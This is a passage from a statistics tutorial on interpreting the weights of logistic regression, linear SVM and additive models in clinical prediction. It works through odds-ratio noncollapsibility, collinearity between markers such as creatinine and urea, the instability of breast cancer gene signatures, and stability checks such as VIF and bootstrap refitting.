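| Creatinine, per mg/dL | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Confusion | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

By standardised weight, age is the most important feature on the general ward and the least important on the geriatric ward, although the same formula gives each patient the same prediction on both. The standardised weights show which feature accounts for most of the differences in score between patients on a ward, but not which feature matters most for an individual patient. To find that, a doctor can multiply each weight by the difference between the patient's value and that of a reference patient. For example, a patient aged 62 with a creatinine of 5 gets 0.1 from age and 2.8 from creatinine, regardless of the ward's ranking.

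Standardising also makes the weights of yes-or-no features harder to read. Confusion has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the general ward, so its weight corresponds to a 0.3 increase in confusion, even though a patient is either confused or not. Many analysts therefore standardise the measurements and leave the yes-or-no features unchanged, which makes each weight easier to read on its own but means the weights are no longer on a common scale.

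Changing a feature's units in a plain logistic regression rescales its weight but leaves the predictions unchanged. With a ridge or lasso penalty, the choice of units affects the predictions. Ridge penalises the square of each weight, and the squared weight on creatinine is 0.49 in mg/dL but 0.00006 in µmol/L, about 7,800 times smaller. The penalty therefore shrinks the weight noticeably in mg/dL and hardly at all in µmol/L. Analysts standardise features before training so that the penalty applies to them equally. Anyone reading published weights from a ridge or lasso model needs to know whether they are on the original or the standardised scale, and papers don't always make this clear.

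### Why an odds ratio changes when an unrelated feature is added

Adding a feature to a logistic regression can change the weights of the existing features, even when the new feature is unrelated to them. In ordinary linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as blood pressure, adding an unrelated feature changes the existing weights only through chance variation.

Suppose a trial tests a drug on equal numbers of older and younger patients and gives it to a random half of each group. Among the older patients, 20% recover without the drug and 50% with it. Among the younger, 50% recover without it and 80% with it. The drug raises the odds of recovery from 0.25 to 1 in the older group and from 1 to 4 in the younger group, so the odds ratio is 4 in both. Over all patients, 35% recover without the drug and 65% with it, so the odds rise from 0.54 to 1.86 and the odds ratio is 3.45.

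A logistic regression that includes the age group therefore gives the drug a weight of 1.39, and one that leaves it out gives 1.24. Confounding can't explain this change, because a confounder distorts the comparison by being related to both the treatment and the outcome, and here the age group is unrelated to who got the drug. Odds ratios can change in this way even without confounding, a property statisticians call noncollapsibility. The difference in risk doesn't have this property, and is 30 percentage points among the old, among the young and overall.

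Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, trace the effect to the shape of the logistic curve. If a drug has an odds ratio of 4, a patient whose chance of recovery is x without it has a chance of 4x/(1+3x) with it, and this formula gives a curve. Suppose equal numbers of patients have chances of 20% and 50% without the drug. With it, their chances rise to 50% and 80%, which average 65%. Applying the formula to their average chance without the drug, 35%, gives 68% instead. The change in the average from 35% to 65% corresponds to a smaller odds ratio, 3.45. Risk differences and risk ratios correspond to straight lines, so averaging before or after applying them gives the same result.

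Daniel and colleagues construct a randomised example in which the odds ratio is 10 for every patient but about 1.6 overall. Most of these patients are nearly certain either to have the outcome or not to have it, so multiplying their odds by 10 hardly changes their risk. Noncollapsibility moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, as *Rothman diagrams* (2023) points out, so it can't make a harmful feature look protective.

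Another way to understand the change is to imagine that each patient has a hidden severity of illness and dies if it crosses a threshold. The weights measure how far each feature moves the severity. Nobody observes severity, so it has no natural unit, and logistic regression measures the movement relative to the variation the features leave unexplained. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, note that the variance of this unexplained part is fixed at 3.29 in every logistic regression. When a new feature explains some of the variation, the unit in effect gets smaller, so the same movement in severity gets a larger weight.

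Norton and Dowd demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated observations of mutually independent features. When they added two strong predictors, the odds ratio for one of the original features rose from 2.72 to 38.66, while its average effect on the probability changed only from 19.7 to 20.3 percentage points per unit. They conclude that "there is no single odds ratio" for a feature, and that researchers shouldn't compare odds ratios between models with different features or between studies of different populations.

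Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) considers the problem trivial for rare diseases and usually small for common ones. In his example, 22.5% of people get the disease, and the odds ratio for the exposure is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 after. Norton and Dowd's simulation is extreme, because the two added features explain far more of the outcome than a new laboratory value normally would.

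The change is larger when the left-out feature spreads patients' risks more widely. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example in which treatment has a weight of 1.0 in both halves of the patients. If the risks without treatment are 18% and 62%, the overall weight is 0.79. The change is smaller for the invented hospital model. If the hospital has equal numbers of the two types of patient in the first table, and confusion is equally common in both, leaving out age and creatinine reduces the weight on confusion from 1.0 to 0.91. Pearce therefore seems right about most single odds ratios, but models of common outcomes with strong predictors need more care.

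Noncollapsibility also undermines a popular check for confounding. Many researchers add a suspected confounder to the model and treat it as one if the weight of interest changes by more than 10%. Schuster and colleagues warn that in logistic regression, part of this change can come from noncollapsibility. In their example of 349 adults from Amsterdam, the weight of high cholesterol on high blood pressure was 0.90 without physical activity in the model and 0.93 with it, a change of only 3%. When they instead reweighted the adults to balance physical activity between the cholesterol groups, the weight was 0.99, so they put the true confounding at 10%.

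The general warning is sound, but the example is weak. The standard error of the first two weights is 0.23, far larger than any of these differences. Noncollapsibility should also make the overall, reweighted figure closer to zero than the figure from the model with both features, but it is further away (0.99 compared with 0.93). Chance or a poorly fitting model is a more likely explanation for that gap.

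Norton and Dowd recommend reporting the average change in probability over all patients in the data. To calculate it, the analyst uses the model to predict every patient's risk as if they were confused, then as if they were not, and compares the two averages. In the hospital with equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the average risk is 13.1% without confusion and 27.2% with it. Daniel and colleagues recommend a similar calculation to get an overall odds ratio from a model that adjusts for other features. The average difference of 14 percentage points is too high for the 60-year-old and too low for the 80-year-old. In Norton and Dowd's data on prescription drugs, the effect of a year of age varied up to threefold between people. Reporting a few example patients next to the average would show this variation.

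The ratio of two weights is more stable than either weight, because the unit cancels out. The simulation was built so that one feature had twice the effect of another. The ratio of their weights was 1.8 in the small model and 2.0 in the large one, while the weights more than tripled. A statement such as "confusion counts for as much as 20 years of age" (1.0/0.5 = 2 decades) is therefore fairly safe when someone adds a feature unrelated to both. It is much less safe if the new feature is correlated with one of them, because the correlation can change the weights for reasons other than the unit.

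### What the weights of a linear SVM measure

A linear SVM has the same kind of score, but training chooses the weights by a different rule. Let yᵢ be +1 if patient i died and −1 if they survived, and let sᵢ be the patient's score, w·xᵢ + b, where w is the list of weights, xᵢ the patient's features and b the constant. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ)

The first term is half the squared length of w, that is, half the sum of the squared weights. The margin is the strip of patients with scores between −1 and +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin. The second term adds up the hinge losses. For a patient who died, the loss is 0 if their score is 1 or more, 0.6 if it is 0.4, and 2 if it is −1. The analyst picks C, and a larger value puts more emphasis on getting the training patients right and less on keeping the margin wide.

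Patients on the correct side and outside the margin add nothing to the hinge loss, and deleting them wouldn't change the weights. The weights of an SVM therefore depend only on the patients who are hard to classify, while in logistic regression every patient has some influence. Because the first term is a ridge penalty, units matter here too, and switching creatinine to µmol/L without standardising gives a different classifier.

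Suppose an SVM with the same three features has the score

−1.2 + 0.3 × (decades over 60) + 0.4 × (mg/dL of creatinine above 1) + 0.8 × (1 if confused)

Each weight of the linear SVM is still the amount a feature adds to the score per unit. Confusion adds 0.8 to anyone's score, on a scale where 1 is the distance from the boundary to the edge of the margin. This raises the score of the 80-year-old with a creatinine of 2 from −0.2 to 0.6, which changes the prediction from survival to death. It raises the 60-year-old's score from −1.2 to −0.4, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The weight for age is 0.3 per decade, so confusion adds as much to the score as 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 decades of age. But e^0.8 is not an odds ratio, because the SVM's score is not a log-odds.

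Under the SVM's hinge loss, the best score for a group of patients with identical features depends only on whether death is more likely than survival. Suppose 30% of the group die. If every patient gets a score s between −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.3(1 − s) + 0.7(1 + s) = 1 + 0.4s, which is smallest at s = −1. If 10% die, the average loss is 1 + 0.8s, and the best score is again −1. Under logistic regression, the best scores would be −0.8 for the first group and −2.2 for the second.

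This can drastically change the weights. Imagine a large dataset that contains only the four kinds of patient in the first table, dying at exactly the rates given there. None of the rates is above 50%, so a score of −1 is best for every kind of patient, and the SVM can achieve this with a constant of −1 and all weights at zero. Confusion at least roughly doubles the risk of death in these data, yet its weight is zero, so a zero weight doesn't show that confusion is unrelated to death.

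Analysts usually deal with rare outcomes by penalising errors more heavily for the patients who had them. If errors on patients who died count five times as much as other errors, the SVM tends to give a positive score wherever the risk of death is above one in six, and the weights are no longer zero. But the weights then depend on the factor of five, so it should be reported with them. The factor may reflect a judgement about how bad it is to miss a death, or just a software setting that balances the two groups.

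### What Platt scaling adds

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, turns an SVM's scores into probabilities. The analyst takes the SVM's scores for a set of patients, ideally ones it was not trained on, and fits a logistic regression with the score s as its only feature:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + c)))

Suppose this gives a = 1.5 and c = −1 for the SVM above. The 60-year-old then has a risk of 5.7%, or 16.8% if confused, and the 80-year-old has a risk of 21.4%, or 47.5% if confused. As long as a is positive, the order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. Patients with equal scores get equal probabilities, even if their true risks differ.

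Confusion adds 0.8 to the score and therefore 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the log-odds, so it multiplies the predicted odds by e^1.2 = 3.3. But Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a and c, to the outcomes. It multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios as the hinge loss set them. In a logistic regression, the weight on confusion is the value that best accounts for the deaths of confused and clear-headed patients who are alike on the other features. The 3.3 is not an estimate of that comparison, as a logistic regression's odds ratio would be, and the usual confidence intervals for odds ratios don't apply to it.

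If a second hospital fits its own a and c to the same SVM and gets a = 1, the odds ratio for confusion drops to e^0.8 = 2.2, even though the SVM's weights are unchanged. Logistic regression is a better choice than a calibrated SVM for someone who wants odds ratios.

### Three or more diagnoses

So far each model has had two possible outcomes. A model that chooses between several diagnoses usually has a separate list of weights, and a separate score, for each of them. Multiclass logistic regression converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

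P(diagnosis k) = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

Adding the same vector v to the weights of every diagnosis changes all of a patient's scores by the same amount, v·x. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the probability formula by e^(v·x), which cancels, so every patient's probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a logistic regression classifies breathless patients as having pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or heart failure, and the weights for fever are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. Adding 1 to each gives 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, which makes fever seem to be evidence for all three diagnoses, while subtracting 1 gives 0, −0.8 and −1.5, which makes it seem to be evidence for none. All three sets of weights give the same predicted probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between the weights. A single weight, including its sign, therefore has no meaning on its own. Pneumonia's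 weight is 1.5 above heart failure's in all three sets, so fever always multiplies the odds of pneumonia against heart failure by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

Software prints only one version of the weights. With a ridge penalty, it prints the version in which each feature's weights add up to zero, here 0.77, −0.03 and −0.73, because that version has the smallest sum of squared weights. The weight for a blood clot is now slightly negative because of the penalty, not the patient data.

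Many statistical packages instead set all the weights of a reference diagnosis to zero. This gives the other weights a clear meaning, as log-odds relative to the reference, but readers easily forget it. For example, in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained an additive model on the records of all births in the United States in 2011 to predict whether an infant lived or died, with 11 categories for the cause of death. With "alive" as the reference, the curve for every cause fell as birthweight rose to 3 kg, so low weight seemed to increase all the risks in much the same way. A medical expert who looked at the plots asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause.

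The smallest babies had a lower predicted probability of dying in an accident than heavier ones. Their predicted probability of being alive had fallen even more, so the ratio of accidental death to survival, which the plot showed, had gone up.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that adds the same function to every class, which leaves the predictions unchanged. They choose the function so that each class's curve rises where the class's predicted probability rises on average and falls where that probability falls, while keeping the curves as smooth as possible. The method also works for multiclass logistic regression. It makes the signs much more trustworthy, but they still describe an average over patients.

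For an individual, the effect can go the other way. If the three diagnoses are equally likely for a patient without fever, fever lowers the probability of a blood clot from 33% to 27%, because it is stronger evidence for pneumonia. In a second patient, the probabilities without fever are 2% for pneumonia and 49% for each of the other two diagnoses. Fever then raises the probability of a clot to 63% and lowers that of heart failure. No choice of v gives the weight for a blood clot the right sign for both patients.

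A linear SVM usually handles several diagnoses by training several two-way classifiers, either one for each diagnosis against all the others or one for each pair. In a classifier that separates pneumonia from all other diagnoses, the weight on fever can change when the hospital's mix of those other diagnoses changes. A weight in a pairwise classifier is easier to understand because it involves only two named diagnoses, but ten diagnoses require 45 classifiers, and fever has a weight in each.

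## Checking whether correlated features make the weights unreliable

The weight on creatinine in the invented hospital model describes the difference in prediction between patients who are alike in age and confusion but differ in creatinine. Most hospitals have plenty of such patients. The comparison gets much harder if the model also includes urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Urea and creatinine usually rise together, so few patients have the same urea but very different creatinine. This problem, known as multicollinearity or collinearity, can make a model's individual weights close to arbitrary without harming its predictions.

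### Three models that nearly agree

Suppose an analyst standardises urea and creatinine to a standard deviation of 1 and finds a correlation of 0.95 between them. Among patients with the same urea, creatinine then has a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. The weight on creatinine describes a difference of 1 in creatinine with urea unchanged, which is more than three standard deviations among these patients.

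The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much this costs:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. With only one other feature it is the squared correlation, so the VIF is 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10. The VIF multiplies the variance of the estimated weight, so the standard error goes up by a factor of √10, roughly three. It would take about ten times as many patients to make up for this. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.)

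Now compare three possible models:

| Weight on creatinine | Weight on urea | What a reader might conclude | Score if both are 1 | Score if creatinine is 1 and urea 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both markers matter equally | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Only creatinine matters | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | High urea is protective | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The models differ only in the weight they give to the gap between the two markers, which has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32. The creatinine-only scores therefore differ from the equal-weights scores by a standard deviation of 0.16, and the scores with the reversed sign differ from them by 0.32. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1. If they are log-odds, a difference of 0.32 raises a 12% risk to 16% or lowers it to 9%. That isn't negligible, but it takes data from many patients to find out which figure is right.

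Suppose each weight would have a standard error of 0.2 if the markers were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 0.64, so a weight of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 1.8, which includes every weight in the table. The sum of the two weights still has a standard error of 0.2, but their difference has a standard error of 1.26. The data show that the kidney markers have a combined weight of about 1, but contain almost no information about how to divide it between them. An analyst who looked at the p-values one at a time would find neither marker significant and might discard both.

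The three models' predictions diverge if the markers become less correlated, as can happen with stomach bleeding, which raises urea much more than creatinine. On a ward where the correlation is only 0.5, the difference between the equal-weights and reversed-sign scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.32. Collinearity is therefore harmless to predictions only as long as new patients show the same correlations as the old ones.

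### What ridge and lasso do with the pair

Ridge adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the equal-weights model, 1 for the creatinine-only model and 2.5 for the model with the reversed sign. When all three fit about equally well, ridge tends towards equal weights. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1, 1 and 2 for the same three models. The reversed-sign model still has the largest penalty, but the other two have the same penalty, so small differences in fit determine the choice between them.

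The table shows the weights on creatinine and urea in two hypothetical samples of patients from the same hospital. The two features have a correlation of 0.95 in both samples. The weights come from linear regression with no penalty, with ridge and with lasso, where ridge and lasso both use a moderate penalty strength of 0.1.

| | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.81 and 0.14 | 0.93 and 0 |
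| Second sample | −0.2 and 1.2 | 0.24 and 0.71 | 0 and 0.91 |

Ridge multiplies the sum of the weights by 1.95/(1.95 + 0.1) = 0.95 and their difference by 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1) = 0.33, where 1.95 and 0.05 are 1 plus and 1 minus the correlation. In the first sample, the sum goes from 1 to 0.95 and the difference from 2 to 0.67, so the weights become 0.81 and 0.14. Ridge barely changes the sum, which the data determine well, but strongly shrinks the difference, which they determine poorly. The split is more even only because of the penalty, which would pull the two weights towards each other even if only creatinine mattered.

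In the first sample, lasso starts from weights of 1.5 for creatinine and −0.5 for urea. Moving both towards zero by the same amount reduces the penalty but keeps their sum at 1, so the scores hardly change. This continues until urea's weight reaches zero and creatinine's reaches 1.0. Lasso then shrinks only creatinine's weight, to 0.93. Urea's weight stays at zero because changing it would improve the fit by less than it would add to the penalty. In the second sample, the same steps remove creatinine instead.

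In the first sample, an unpenalized regression on urea alone would give it a weight of 0.93, almost as much as the 1.03 that creatinine gets alone. So the zero from lasso means that urea adds little once creatinine is in the model. scikit-learn's guide warns against the mistake of concluding that such a feature is unrelated to the outcome. In the guide's wage data, the weights for age and work experience had opposite signs when there was almost no penalty, and the signs swapped in some refits. Ridge made both weights positive, and lasso dropped one of the two features.

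The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. In theory, it can keep strongly correlated features together while still setting other weights to zero (*Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, 2020), but the results on real patients are less encouraging.

### Seventy genes, and seventy others

The best-known case of unstable features comes from cancer genetics. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. Other groups' published lists shared almost no genes with it.

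Different patients and laboratory methods could have explained the mismatch, so Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) used only van 't Veer's data and method in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*. The method ranks genes by their correlation with the outcome and keeps the top 70. The researchers also built classifiers from lower-ranked genes, first those ranked 71 to 140, then 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these classifiers predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. When the researchers drew new training sets of 77 patients by resampling the original 96, the top-70 lists from any two sets shared an average of only 12.2 genes.

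Ein-Dor and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the 5,852 genes were related to survival. The published genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the outcome, and the random error in each correlation was about 0.1, so a gene's exact rank was largely due to chance. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* adds that genes in the same biological process tend to be active together, so different training sets can easily yield different genes from the same process.

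Considering all genes together, rather than one at a time as van 't Veer's method does, can make the list of selected genes less stable. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compares eight methods on four breast cancer datasets. Lasso, the elastic net and a procedure that repeatedly removes the features that contribute least to a linear SVM all produced less stable lists than a t-test on each gene. Lasso avoids redundant genes, so it has to choose among near-equivalents. The elastic net's inventors designed it to fix this problem, but it was no more stable. With a simple classifier, 100 genes chosen at random reached an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.63 for lasso's genes and 0.66 for the t-test's. None of the methods was significantly better than random choice.

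As the number of patients grows, the list of genes stabilizes much more slowly than the predictions do. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two studies would typically need several thousand patients each for their lists to share half their genes. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, which pooled eight breast cancer datasets, reports that 200 to 300 samples were enough for 90 to 95% agreement between the predicted outcomes.

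Two studies of whether the published signatures agree on individual patients drew opposite conclusions from compatible results. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* found high agreement, with two tests that were entering clinical use agreeing on 77 to 81% of patients. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* compared nine signatures with similar accuracy and called the agreement low, because they were not unanimous for half of the samples. If nine tests classify each patient's prognosis as good or poor and are unanimous for half the patients, pairs of tests must agree on 72 to 89% of patients on average, a range that includes the first study's figures. Two tests with similar average accuracy can therefore give about one patient in five a different prognosis.

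### The same problem with twenty features

Clinical models usually have far fewer features than genetic ones, but the features can be just as redundant. In *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models*, Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict dry mouth and swallowing problems after radiotherapy. The main features, radiation doses to neighbouring organs, tend to rise and fall together. The researchers simulated patients who resembled 740 people with head and neck cancer, at two levels of collinearity, with a median VIF of 5 or 7 at the lower level and 43 at the higher.

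A simulation study compared eight ways of training a logistic regression and found no effect of collinearity on the predictions. But collinearity made the choice of features and the signs of their weights less repeatable with every method, especially lasso. The test patients came from the same simulated population as the training patients, so the study couldn't show what happens when the correlations change.

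In radiotherapy they do change, because planners adjust the doses to reduce the risk that the model predicts. If collinearity has left one organ with a weight of zero or below, the planning will steer radiation towards it. Leeuwenberg and colleagues give this as the reason why collinearity matters so much here, even when the model predicts well. (Whether a weight can ever support such a decision is a causal question, which needs more than stable weights.)

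Dobies and Huscher (2026), in *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models*, found that lasso selected different numbers of features from the same patients. They used it to choose among 20 features in a Berlin study of people aged 70 and over, and repeated the analysis 500 times with different random seeds. The seed only decides how cross-validation divides the participants, which affects how strong a penalty the software picks. For deaths, the model kept between 13 and 20 features. For a combined outcome of death and cardiovascular events, it kept between 3 and 16, although a model with 3 features had a similar c-index (0.685) to one with 16 (0.694).

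Dobies and Huscher's tables contain a real version of the kidney example. The features included creatinine, cystatin C (another blood marker of kidney function) and an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Lasso dropped creatinine from the smaller printed models, but in the larger ones creatinine had a negative weight, as if a high level were protective, while cystatin C had a positive weight. The negative weight could have a real cause, since muscle produces creatinine and a low level can be a sign of frailty, but a weight that appears with some random seeds and not others is poor evidence for that. Increasing the number of cross-validation groups from 10 to 15 made the models for the combined outcome somewhat more stable and the models for deaths less stable. The elastic net had no clear advantage over lasso.

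With very few patients, collinearity and feature selection can make the predictions unstable as well as the weights. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a logistic regression from 2026 that uses three features from brain scans to predict whether a drug will work in people with too much growth hormone. Its developers had data on 49 patients. When they repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, they selected the three features again in 50.5%, 27.0% and 15.5% of the repetitions. On average, 26% of the new models classified a given patient differently from the original model, and for 6 of the 49 patients, most of the new models did.

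### Equally accurate additive models

Additive models, which replace straight lines with curves, still have this problem. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models on ten datasets, six of them medical, with several algorithms. The average AUROCs of the four best-performing types differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but their curves supported different interpretations.

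In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, models built from small decision trees showed risk dipping at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Smooth splines showed no such dips. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree models still learned a jump at 225. A plausible medical explanation is therefore not enough to choose between the models, and it is safer to look for patterns that several algorithms find.

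Some of the disagreement came from correlated features. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of the tree method. One works through all the features in turn, and the other always picks whichever feature helps most at that step, so it uses fewer of them. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, the first version showed a clear effect of race and the second almost none, though their prediction errors differed by only 0.5%. The second version could still use race indirectly through correlated features. As with lasso, the absence of an effect on the plot is weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

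Using fewer features can also make predictions worse for small groups. On census data about income, the sparser model's prediction error was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people. A hospital model could fail in the same way for patients with a rare disease, because a feature that matters for only a few patients hardly reduces the average error.

### Four checks, in order

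The first check is a table of correlations between all pairs of features, which takes seconds and would show the link between creatinine and urea. It can miss relationships among three or more features. For example, the anion gap, a common laboratory value, is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. If those three varied independently and by equal amounts, the absolute correlation between each of them and the anion gap would be only about 0.58, even though together they determine it exactly.

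The VIF catches such cases because it compares each feature with all the others at once. For the anion gap, it would be infinite. Many analysts treat a VIF above 10 as high, but this is only a convention, and a VIF of 5 already more than doubles the standard error. High values don't always matter. For example, age and its square are strongly correlated, but readers look at the whole curve and don't need the separate weights.

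VIFs should be calculated for all the candidate features. *Construction and validation of a nomogram model for cognitive impairment* calculates them only for the 15 features that lasso kept, and reports no significant collinearity. Lasso tends to remove one of each correlated pair, so low VIFs afterwards are reassuring about the remaining weights but don't show what the dropped features might have contributed. The paper's VIF table also lists a value of 0.172, although the minimum is 1. Judging by the other numbers in that row, it should be 1.172.

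The next check is to refit the model on resampled patients. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws patients at random from the dataset, with repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then trains the model again and records every weight. Doing this 1,000 times shows how often each feature is selected and how often its weight changes sign. Each round has to repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of features and penalty. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes early work by Altman and Andersen in which repeating the whole procedure gave a much wider range of uncertainty for each patient's risk than the final model alone did.

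Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a feature stable. Austin and Tu kept the features that were selected in at least 60% of bootstrap samples and got a small model that predicted deaths after a heart attack very well. *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity* required 70%, along with the same sign in at least 90% of the samples where the feature was selected.

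Correlated features can each miss any such threshold even if most samples include at least one of them, so the last check is to group them. *A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms* reports that lasso selected the liver enzymes AST and ALT in 55% and 53% of bootstrap samples, so both would fail a 60% rule. If the two selections were independent, at least one enzyme would appear in 79% of samples. If lasso tended to select one enzyme when it left out the other, that figure could be as high as 100%, and liver damage would be a very stable predictor even though neither enzyme is. The published percentages can't distinguish these cases, but an analyst with the resampling results can count the samples that include at least one enzyme. For the two kidney markers, the equivalent is to check the sum of their weights.

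A model of brain recordings can have thousands of weights, too many to inspect one by one. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, treat each list of weights as an arrow and measure the angle between arrows from different samples. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two kidney samples in the table of ridge and lasso weights, the cosine is −0.47 without a penalty, 0.48 with ridge and 0 with lasso. Even without a penalty, however, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.86.

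Resampling can make a model look more stable than it is. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew 77 of their 96 patients without repeats, any two training sets had at least 58 patients in common, and the top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes instead of 12.2. Haury and colleagues found that halves of a dataset with no patients in common gave a much better idea of how well a list would hold up in another study. They also found two methods that chose very stable genes but predicted worse than random choice, because outliers consistently attracted them to the same uninformative genes. Stability is therefore necessary for reading a weight as a fact about patients, but it isn't sufficient. (A perfectly stable weight can even belong to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome.)

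### What to do about a correlated group

The two simplest remedies are to keep only one feature of the group or to average the features. Leeuwenberg and colleagues point out that each makes a strong assumption. Keeping only creatinine assumes that urea adds nothing, and averaging assumes that both should have the same weight. When the correlation is very high, the data can rarely confirm either assumption, so the choice has to rest on medical knowledge or practical grounds. If urea tests cost money and hardly improve the predictions, leaving urea out is reasonable, as long as the report doesn't then describe it as unimportant.

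Another option keeps all the information. The analyst can replace the two standardised markers with their average and the gap between them, creatinine minus urea. The three models in the first table then become:

| Original weights | Weight on the average | Weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Replacing two correlated measurements with their average and the gap between them makes it clear what the models agree on and, without a penalty, leaves the predictions exactly the same. The average and the gap are uncorrelated, so "holding the other constant" describes real patients. Doctors can also interpret both, since the average reflects kidney function and an unusual gap can point to bleeding or dehydration. This works best for small groups of measurements that a doctor would recognise. With fifty correlated measurements,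 ridge is more practical, though little should then be read into the individual weights.

Modelers can also use medical knowledge to constrain the weights directly. More radiation to healthy tissue shouldn't reduce complications, so Leeuwenberg and colleagues included a method that forbids negative weights on doses. This rules out models that fit the data but contradict what doctors know. However, because the constraint guarantees that the signs of these weights look sensible, the signs are no longer evidence that the model is right.

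For gene data, *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics* proposes combining genes into sets before training and using each set as a feature. Haury and colleagues instead selected individual genes first and then looked up their biological functions. They found that the functions were about as unstable as the genes, which suggests that genes should be grouped before selection.

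### The case for equal weights

If the data can't determine how to divide the weight within a group of correlated features, the analyst can give every feature the same weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that models with equal weights often predict about as well as those with carefully estimated weights. This is partly because scores built from positively correlated features resemble each other whatever the exact weights are. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5, a score that gives them weights of 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that weights them equally.

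Equal weights can even predict better than separately estimated ones. Suppose creatinine has a true weight of 1 and urea has a true weight of 0. With the correlation of 0.95 and the sample size from the first example, a linear regression that estimates the two weights separately has an average squared error of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 in the score. A model that estimates one common weight has an error of 0.2² = 0.04 from estimation plus 0.16² = 0.025 from splitting the weight equally, so its total error is lower, about 0.065, even though its weights are wrong. With ten times as many patients, the separate weights are clearly better, with an error of 0.008 compared to 0.029 for the equal weights.

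*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to hospital checklists. A language model generates candidate yes-or-no rules, a separate program tests them on patient data, and each rule it keeps is worth one point. On eight prediction tasks, the checklists reached AUROCs comparable to those of more flexible interpretable models. The models differed in their rules as well as their weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal weighting, but it does show that a score can perform well without precise weights.

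The mechanical reading of an equal weight still holds, since each rule adds one point. The drawback is that the weight does not estimate how strongly that rule is related to the outcome compared with the others.

A measurement can also have more influence than others when every rule is worth the same number of points, because several rules can use it. One of the checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis and has four rules, three of them about the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second. A patient gets one point if that volume is at most 50% of the expected value, and another if it is at most 30%. A patient at 28% therefore gets both points from a single measurement, which is enough for the high-risk category.

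## Checking for weights on features unrelated to the disease

With enough data, the weights of correlated features become stable, but a stable weight can still belong to a feature unrelated to the disease. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, can't predict the outcome by itself, but the best possible model uses it because it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the simplest case. One sensor picks up the brain signal of interest plus some noise, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

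x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

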